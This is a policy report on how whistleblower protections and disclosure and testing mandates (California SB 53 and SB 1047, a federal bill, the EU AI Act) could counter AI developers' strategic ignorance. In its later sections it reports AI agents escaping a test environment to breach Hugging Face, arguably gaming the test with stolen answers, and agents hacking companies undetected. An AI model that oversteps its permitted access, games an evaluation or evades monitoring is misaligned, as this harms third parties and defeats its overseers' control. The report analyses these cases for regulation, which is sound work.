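# Whistleblower protections and disclosure mandates as remedies for strategic ignorance in AI

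## What strategic ignorance is and how a law can make it costly

Strategic ignorance is the use of not-knowing to gain an advantage or avoid responsibility. Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, introduced the term to her field in 2007 and has since applied it to drug makers, banks, governments and newspaper owners. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models are usually best able to find out how dangerous those models are, and finding out can cost them money. A developer that learns its model could help someone make a biological weapon may have to report the fact, delay the release, pay for a fix and later explain itself in court. It can avoid these problems, at least for a while, by not checking.

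Legislators in California, Illinois, Washington and Brussels have passed or proposed rules that could change this calculation. They mostly talk about transparency and accountability, so reading these rules as remedies for strategic ignorance is an interpretation.

### Not looking and not telling

*The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) treats ignorance as an asset that helps institutions command resources and deny liability after a crisis. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, a research note on method, quotes McGoey's definition from that article, which begins with "practices of obfuscation and deliberate insulation from unsettling information". The University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), an announcement of her book *The Unknowers*, defines strategic ignorance more briefly as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any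 environment" to gain or keep power.

In *Making a buck in a blind man's world* (2012), McGoey argues that ignorance was useful both before and after the 2008 financial crash. During the boom, silence about the risks let profitable trading continue, and after the crash the people who had kept silent pointed to their earlier ignorance as an excuse. Her openDemocracy essay, *The power of ignorance and the problem of abundance*, adds that banks that did not know their own exposure to bad assets could use that ignorance to frighten governments into rescuing them.

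A plainer example is Qatar's response to the deaths of migrant workers building World Cup stadiums. McGoey told the University of Essex that officials there refused to investigate the deaths properly and found it easier to record them as accidents. If so, they had no damning report to hide because they had never commissioned one.

Choosing not to find something out is different from secrecy, where an organisation knows something and does not tell. McGoey uses strategic ignorance to cover both. In an interview with New Humanist, she included the hiding of evidence of environmental harm by Monsanto and ExxonMobil. This wide definition makes sense for a sociologist of power, since the public is uninformed either way. A legislator needs the narrower one, because an order to disclose what a company knows can, if the state can enforce it, bring out a bad test result but has no effect on a company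 that never ran the test.

Outsiders can find it very hard to tell strategic ignorance from secrecy. McGoey's main case in *The logic of strategic ignorance* is Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked the manufacturer, Sanofi-Aventis, for a further safety trial. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*, the company enrolled 24,000 patients in five months, and a routine review then found that the doctor who had enrolled the most, at $400 per patient, had invented some patients and falsified data on others. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had helped to monitor that doctor's site for the contractor PPD, told a congressional hearing that PPD and Aventis both knew of the problems and took no action, as Outsourcing-Pharma reported in *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007). If Cisneros was right, this was secrecy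 that passed for ignorance. McGoey observes that doctors, regulators and manufacturers competed over who could claim to have known least.

Each of the two problems has a corresponding legal duty. A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority or the public about something it has found or something that has happened. A testing duty requires it to look for risks, whether or not it suspects any.

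### Why willful blindness rarely covers the missing test

Courts have long used the doctrine of willful blindness to treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a probable fact as if they knew it. The leading modern statement of the doctrine in the United States is *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case in which the US Supreme Court (2011) set two requirements. The defendant must personally believe it highly probable that the fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

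The defendant in that case, Pentalpha, had done both. It copied a successful fryer made by the French company SEB, choosing a model sold overseas that its chief executive knew would probably carry no US patent markings. It then hired an attorney to check whether it was free to sell the product, but didn't tell the attorney that the design was a copy. The Court could think of no motive for withholding this except to be able to claim plausible deniability.

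The US Supreme Court meant the test to be narrow. A lower court had found against Pentalpha on the ground that it showed "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Court rejected that standard because a known risk is less than a high probability, and a company can be indifferent without actively trying to stay ignorant. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that even the narrow test went too far because willful blindness is not knowledge and judges should not stretch a statute that requires knowledge.

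A developer that never ran a test will usually fall short of both requirements. Its managers may sincerely think a dangerous capability is unlikely. A 5% chance that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is alarming, but it is not a high probability. Leaving a test off the schedule is also an omission, whereas Pentalpha took active steps. This is an inference from the Court's wording in a patent case, and some AI cases would come closer to meeting the requirements. For example, a company that cancelled a planned weapons test because the early results looked bad would closely resemble Pentalpha. Even then, the doctrine only satisfies another law's knowledge requirement and does not create a duty to investigate.

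### Why a duty to report can backfire

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) uses a formal model to show why requiring companies to disclose what they find can reduce how much they find. Such a requirement is the obvious next step if courts will not punish companies for failing to test.

In the model, a firm does not know the expected harm, h, that its product causes, but can learn it by spending k on tests. Buyers know the possible values of h and how likely each is, but not the value for this product or whether the firm knows it. They pay less the more harm they expect. The firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is h is π(h).

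Suppose disclosure is compulsory. A firm that tests must publish h and earns π(h). A firm that does not test has nothing to publish, so buyers assume the average harm, E(h), and the firm earns π(E(h)). The test is therefore worth

E[π(h)] − π(E(h))

to the firm, which runs it only if k is no larger. The amount is positive, because a firm that knows h can set a better price, but it may be small. With a straight-line demand curve it is exactly half of what the information is worth to society.

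When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Buyers grow suspicious of silent firms but can't assume the worst, because some of them really have no results. Testing is worth more to a firm than it is under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can hide a bad result, and because buyers will suspect it of hiding one if it doesn't test, and pay less for its product. Under mandatory disclosure, every firm with results must publish them, so buyers infer that a silent firm has none and treat its product as average.

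This is a weak argument against disclosure rules for AI. Polinsky and Shavell find that either regime can be better for society overall. When optional disclosure is better, it is because more firms test and more *good* news reaches buyers. The bad news stays hidden, and that is what someone worried about catastrophe wants to know. Polinsky and Shavell add that if the state could perfectly control how much firms test, compulsory disclosure would be desirable and the problem would go away. Actual testing requirements fall far short of that control. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but no heavier, and mattress makers to test for resistance to flame but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

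Of the two liability rules, only strict liability changes the model's results. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. Firms in the model take the required care, so they pay nothing and behave as they would without liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm whatever care it took. Buyers then know they will be compensated and stop caring about h, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still wants to know h because h is now its own cost, though its incentive to find out may be too weak or too strong. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI, because the people killed in an AI-assisted attack may not be customers, and the damages could exceed what the developer can pay.

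The paper is theoretical and has no data on how firms behave. In it, bad news hurts firms through lost sales. An AI developer may fear delay, lawsuits and regulators more, but the argument still applies as long as disclosing a bad result hurts the company more than never obtaining it.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a safety test costs a developer $0.5 million and is worth $2 million to it, perhaps because the results help it fix faults and reassure cautious clients. The test has a 25% chance of a bad result, which would cost the developer $10 million if disclosed.

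If the law allows silence, testing gains 2 − 0.5 = $1.5 million, and the developer tests. If disclosure is compulsory, the expected cost of bad news is 0.25 × 10 = $2.5 million, testing loses $1 million, and the developer does not test. (This is harsher than Polinsky and Shavell's model, where information always keeps some value for the firm.)

The developer could also break the rule by running the test and hiding a bad result. Suppose a hidden result has a probability q of leaking, and a leak costs the same $10 million. Testing and hiding then gains the developer 1.5 − 2.5q million dollars. If q is 20%, the gain is $1 million, so the developer tests and hides a bad result. If q is above 60%, the gain is negative, so the developer stops testing. Better detection of hidden results, without other changes, can therefore lead a company that would have hidden a bad result to skip the test instead.

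A duty to test prevents strategic ignorance only if the expected penalty for violating it is large enough. If testing loses the developer $1 million, the developer complies only when the fine for not testing, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds $1 million. A $1 million fine is too small even if detection is certain, because the developer loses the same amount either way. A $3 million fine works only if the chance of detection is above one in three. That may be hard to achieve, because a skipped test leaves no victim and no leaked file, and often only people who work at the company could report it.

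### Paper trails and the power to refuse

Besides choosing not to test, a developer can notice a danger and avoid writing it down. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that without documentation rules, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive not to record the risks they notice. They quote a lawyers' guide warning companies that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault creates evidence for the other side in a future lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California ruling, as precedent for a company losing in court after its staff had discussed risks in documents that the other side could obtain. One guide and one case do not show how common the habit is among AI developers, but the motive is plausible.

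In Polinsky and Shavell's model, disclosure rules discourage developers from acquiring knowledge, whereas Casper and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of documentation rules. The two accounts seem to conflict, but they are compatible because Casper and colleagues recommend testing as well as disclosure. Their 15 regulatory goals include whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but also a requirement that developers "conduct and report on" internal risk assessments, and another for independent assessments by third parties. The duty to conduct an assessment removes the option not to test, which is what makes disclosure rules backfire in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

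Testing alone may not stop a developer from releasing a harmful system. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can release a system to a sample of users, learn something about its harms and then decide whether to release it to everyone. The developer bears only its own small share of the harm, while the regulator counts the harm to the whole population. So for a middle range of harms, the developer may release a system that the regulator would not, even when both see the same test result. Making the developer pay for damage afterwards does not solve this if the developer is more optimistic than society and so expects to pay little, or if limited liability caps what it pays. The best policy in the model combines compulsory testing with a regulator's power to approve or withdraw the system.

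A testing duty without such power behind it may therefore leave a known danger on the market, though Guerreiro and colleagues do not say so outright. Their model is an awkward guide to strategic ignorance in one respect. Testing in the model means exposing real users to the system, and unregulated developers test on too many people because they discount the harm to everyone else.

### The three remedies and the terms of SB 53

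The laws protect insiders who speak up, require companies to report, and bring in outside auditors. An insider may know which test the company dropped and why. A reporting duty covers only what the company has already found, unless the law also requires testing. An outside auditor can ask whether anyone looked for problems, if the law gives the auditor enough access and a broad enough brief.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which contained whistleblower rules, on September 29, 2024. On September 29, 2025, he signed a lighter successor, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it is still a bill. The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Illinois required outside audits in 2026 with SB 315.

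Much of the vocabulary in this report comes from SB 53. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is a *large* one if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Each large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The word "foreseeable" is useful here because a competent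 developer can foresee a risk that it has never tested for.

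## Whistleblower protection in SB 1047, SB 53 and the federal bill

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign an agreement that would have barred him from disparaging the company for the rest of his life. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

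That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that the companies' broad confidentiality terms kept them quiet. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while the dangers they feared were still legal.

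Whether a law protects reports of legal conduct matters most for strategic ignorance. Skipping a safety test is illegal only if some law requires the test, so an employee who reports the omission may have no violation to report. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a violation of law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the statute also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing.

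### Who may report what, and to whom

The table compares three attempts to improve whistleblower protection: California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed; California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is in force; and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which is pending in the U.S. Congress.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | All employees for violations of law; only "covered employees" for dangers that break no law | Employees and independent contractors, current and former |
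| Dangers that break no law | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Outside recipients | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities; for violations of law, any government agency | Regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress |
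| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief |
| Main remedies | Injunction; civil action by the Attorney General | Lawsuit with a reversed burden of proof, injunction, legal fees, fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

SB 1047 was the broader of the two California bills. It protected warnings about a dangerous model "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. The threshold was still high, because the warning had to concern "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave.

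SB 53 also started with broad coverage. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, but the final amendment narrowed this. In the final law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. Only covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

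It is unclear how many people the definition covers. LawAI thinks it could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident, or only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide. In the meantime, an engineer outside the safety team who sees something alarming can't be sure of being protected.

To use SB 53's danger clause, a covered employee must also have reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they cannot calculate the harm from a new kind of risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who had seen this coming could have used the clause only with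 reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale. The federal bill has no numerical threshold. Sayidali and colleagues add that its "substantial and specific" wording has been used in federal law for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

The federal bill also protects former employees better than SB 53, which does not mention them. It forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a company from cancelling a former employee's equity. No contract can waive the rights the bill creates or force a dispute into arbitration first.

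The federal bill is not yet law. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in May 2025 and was still there in July 2026, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. It has bipartisan sponsors, and 22 groups have written to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Grassley's original text already includes contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

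Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it extends to family members, which would matter in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. The AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Because Article 87 concerns infringements, how far it protects someone who reports a missing test depends on what testing the Act requires.

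None of the three American texts protects employees who take their concerns to the public, whether by talking to a newspaper or by signing an open letter like "A Right to Warn". SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the recipients it lists. But it would apparently still let a company ask a departing researcher to promise never to criticise it in public, as long as the promise left those official routes open.

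### A skipped test under SB 53

Suppose a large frontier developer's published framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, and managers skip the test to meet a launch date. This violates SB 53, which requires the developer to follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the test was skipped can report it to the Attorney General and is protected against retaliation. The employee does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

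SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not list specific tests. A framework that ignored thresholds altogether would break the law, but one that discussed them and left out an important test probably would not.

The employee might still find a violation in what the company has said. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If the company announced that it had thoroughly checked the model for biological risks, but nobody had run the obvious test, the employee could report the announcement. The company could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that had said nothing about biological risks would not need that defense.

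Otherwise the employee must rely on the danger clause, which only covered employees can use. An untested risk can count as foreseeable, but the employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. Evidence such as a rival's published test of a similar model or a few worrying answers to informal prompts might be enough. An employee who is worried only because nobody has tested the model would probably not meet that standard.

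SB 1047 would have protected this second employee better. It would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would also have had to identify, in a written safety protocol, a testing procedure for evaluating the risk with reasonable care. An employee could have reported a missing assessment as a violation, regardless of what the company had promised.

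The federal bill would do less than SB 53 for the employee whose company broke its promise. It protects reports of violations of *federal* law, and breaking a framework that California requires violates state law. Both employees would have to argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Not testing could count as such a failure, but only if the employee reasonably believes there is a specific danger.

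SB 53 protects people who report missing tests mainly where the company has promised to run them. This gives the company a reason to promise less, because a more detailed framework creates more possible violations for employees to report. If a developer deletes a test from its framework and the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement does not cover tests that the framework never included.

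### What happens to people who report

Legal protection is useful only if people trust it enough to come forward. The most relevant evidence comes from outside AI. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from Wikipedia's and the Government Accountability Project's lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields per case from interviews, news reports and academic work, typically taking 90 minutes to three hours. They gave ranges where the sources left some cases unclear.

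Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and 20–30% unjustly lost their jobs. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. This pattern supports protecting both internal and external reports, as SB 53 and the federal bill do.

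At least 90% of the whistleblowers had what Beri and Baker call complete knowledge: they knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. Whistleblowers may therefore be unlikely to expose strategic ignorance, since people seem to come forward when they know what is wrong, and an employee of a company that never tested its model knows only that nobody checked. The figure may exaggerate the pattern, though, because the sample contains only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, and someone with a vague worry is less likely to become one. The sample also has only 30 cases, so this and the other percentages are rough.

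Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, as two American financial regulators do at rates of 10–30%. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes such payments. At those rates, a whistleblower whose report led to SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would receive $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are large enough, partly because whistleblowers may give up unusually lucrative careers.

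There are no official figures yet on how often covered employees use SB 53. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual summary of their reports. So far the public evidence from AI companies consists mainly of disputed dismissals.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety within the previous weeks. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation in this case, and argue that this difficulty alone discourages other employees from raising concerns.

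SB 53 makes such proof easier in the cases it covers. The employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten other covered employees. But the executive's objections may not have qualified, since harm to children from a consumer product is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. She would probably have needed to report a violation of some other law.

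That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this and say they did not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it had lost trust in him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. These accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece co-written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. The three writers help AI whistleblowers or have worked at a frontier AI company, and they openly criticise OpenAI.

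The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not help them. Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists private evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who gives an evaluator evidence of a skipped test has less protection than one who gives the same evidence to the Attorney General, though the evaluator may understand it better. LawAI points out that evaluation companies are not protected from retaliation either.

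The fine for retaliation is unlikely to deter a large developer. California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, and a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for suing. The first criticism goes too far, since SB 53 provides for injunctions, legal fees and a reversed burden of proof, but the law does not set its own time limit.

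### Whether a narrow law works better

LawAI mostly criticises the narrow definition of a covered employee, but it offers one argument for it. The people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably best able to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. This is plausible, and a regulator with few AI experts has good reason to want fewer and better reports. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people.

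But expertise does not explain why SB 53 leaves out contractors. A contractor hired to try to make a model produce weapon designs may know more about the danger than most of the safety team. SB 1047 covered contractors who worked on the risk of critical harm, so California already had a definition that included people with this expertise whether or not they were employees. According to San Francisco Public Press, contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

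San Francisco Public Press reports that companies also wanted the narrower wording to reduce the risk of bad publicity and leaked trade secrets. The concern about secrets is legitimate, but SB 53 already addresses it by limiting who can receive a report. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before sharing a report with another part of government. Letting contractors report to the Attorney General would add some risk of a leak, but much less than letting anyone talk to the press.

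SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously through an internal channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses. This makes it harder for a board to claim later that nobody told it. But if only a small team can use the channel, the company can often guess who wrote the report, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid it to try. Anyone on that team can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI warns that an employee could use the channel properly, lose anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53.

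Whistleblower protection may also change how many people a company tells about a risk. LawAI expects that once a company has reported an imminent critical safety incident to the state, SB 53 will encourage it to tell employees about the report, because those who don't know may report the incident to the Attorney General themselves. But if a company has a bad test result it would rather hide, it has an incentive to tell fewer people, because each person who knows is another possible whistleblower.

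The example in the previous section shows how strong this second incentive might be. In that example, a developer subject to compulsory disclosure gains by testing and hiding a bad result only if the chance of a leak is below 60%. Suppose each employee who knows of the result has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39%, so the developer gains by hiding the result. If better legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 64%, and the developer no longer gains by hiding it. But the developer can reduce that chance to about 18% by telling only ten people.

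The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies restrict information in this way. Doing so would have drawbacks, since engineers can't fix a problem they haven't heard about. SB 1047 partly addressed such restrictions, because its internal channel also accepted complaints that the developer had "failed to disclose known risks to employees", but SB 53's channel has no equivalent.

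## Duties to document and report in SB 53 and the EU AI Act

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk but largely lets them decide how much they find out. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to test them. Neither law clearly required OpenAI to report that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

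A large frontier developer must review its published frontier AI framework at least once a year. It must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Smaller frontier developers' reports need only give basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

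The California Legislature limited these summaries to assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework. If the framework includes no test for chemical weapons, the developer can leave the subject out of its transparency report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

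A developer owes the public no transparency report while it uses a model inside the company before release, even if that use is extensive. Instead, a large developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its own. The word "any" weakens this duty a great deal, because a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing internal risks less thoroughly, as LawAI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and the accompanying proposals for California. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue more generally in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has an incentive to skip risk assessments or do them badly if it must report only what they find and the law sets no minimum for them.

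This is close to the effect that Polinsky and Shavell predicted for mandatory disclosure. SB 53 partly limits it by requiring the framework to cover how the developer assesses the risks of internal use, though a thin description would probably meet this requirement.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement or failing to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

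### Which incidents count

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
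2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The requirement of actual harm was added late in the drafting. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed some of the categories of reportable incidents in response to the bill's opponents, and the final text dates from September 2025. Under this requirement, a foreign government could steal the weights of a dangerous model and the developer would often have nothing to report until someone was hurt, when the state might well already know about it.

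The incident report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend the report but does not have to. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand a technical investigation, so a developer can file its report without investigating further.

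A developer may also never file an incident report, because the 15 days run from when it discovers the incident. A developer that doesn't monitor its models closely will discover fewer incidents. The framework must describe how the developer identifies incidents, but SB 53 sets no standard for this either. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

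### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". By default, this category includes any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Providers must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office on request.

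Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks as well. A provider that ran no such tests would break the law regardless of what it had promised in public, whereas SB 53 mostly holds a developer to tests it chose for itself.

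A provider might still try to comply by running only a few easy tests. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, makes this harder. According to LawAI, the Code calls for evaluation results for the model "fully elicited", which roughly means that testers must bring out everything the model can do. The Code is voluntary and does not bind courts, but OpenAI has signed it, and the European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

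Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Compulsory testing combined with the power to order a model's withdrawal is fairly close to what Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, although the EU does not require approval before release.

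The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 73 requires their providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The maximum fine for failing to report is the same €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of them. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one AI system causes one failure, when harm can also build up from many systems interacting.

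### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models when agents built on them escaped the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena compared the event with SB 53's four categories. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, which ruled out the three categories that require harm and left only deception. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not expect a real attack. The requirement of "materially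 increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest to satisfy, since the breach fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. California took a similar view, saying the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). It is also unclear whether the unreleased model mainly responsible was a frontier model, because OpenAI has not published enough information to show whether the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations.

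A deeper problem with the deception category is that often nobody can tell whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports exist to produce this kind of information. But the standard lets a company that would rather not know benefit from investigating less, because it can then more easily say in good faith that it saw no sign of increased risk.

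### The same breach under the EU AI Act

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but its legal duty to do so was doubtful. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55 as requiring a provider to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. However, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a product or other set-up that uses a model. LawAI explains that the drafters first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose, added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared, and never adapted the definition.

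The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition therefore does not cover the breach.

The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights. LawAI argues that the word "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible and fits the purpose of telling regulators about new dangers, but the guidelines don't bind a court.

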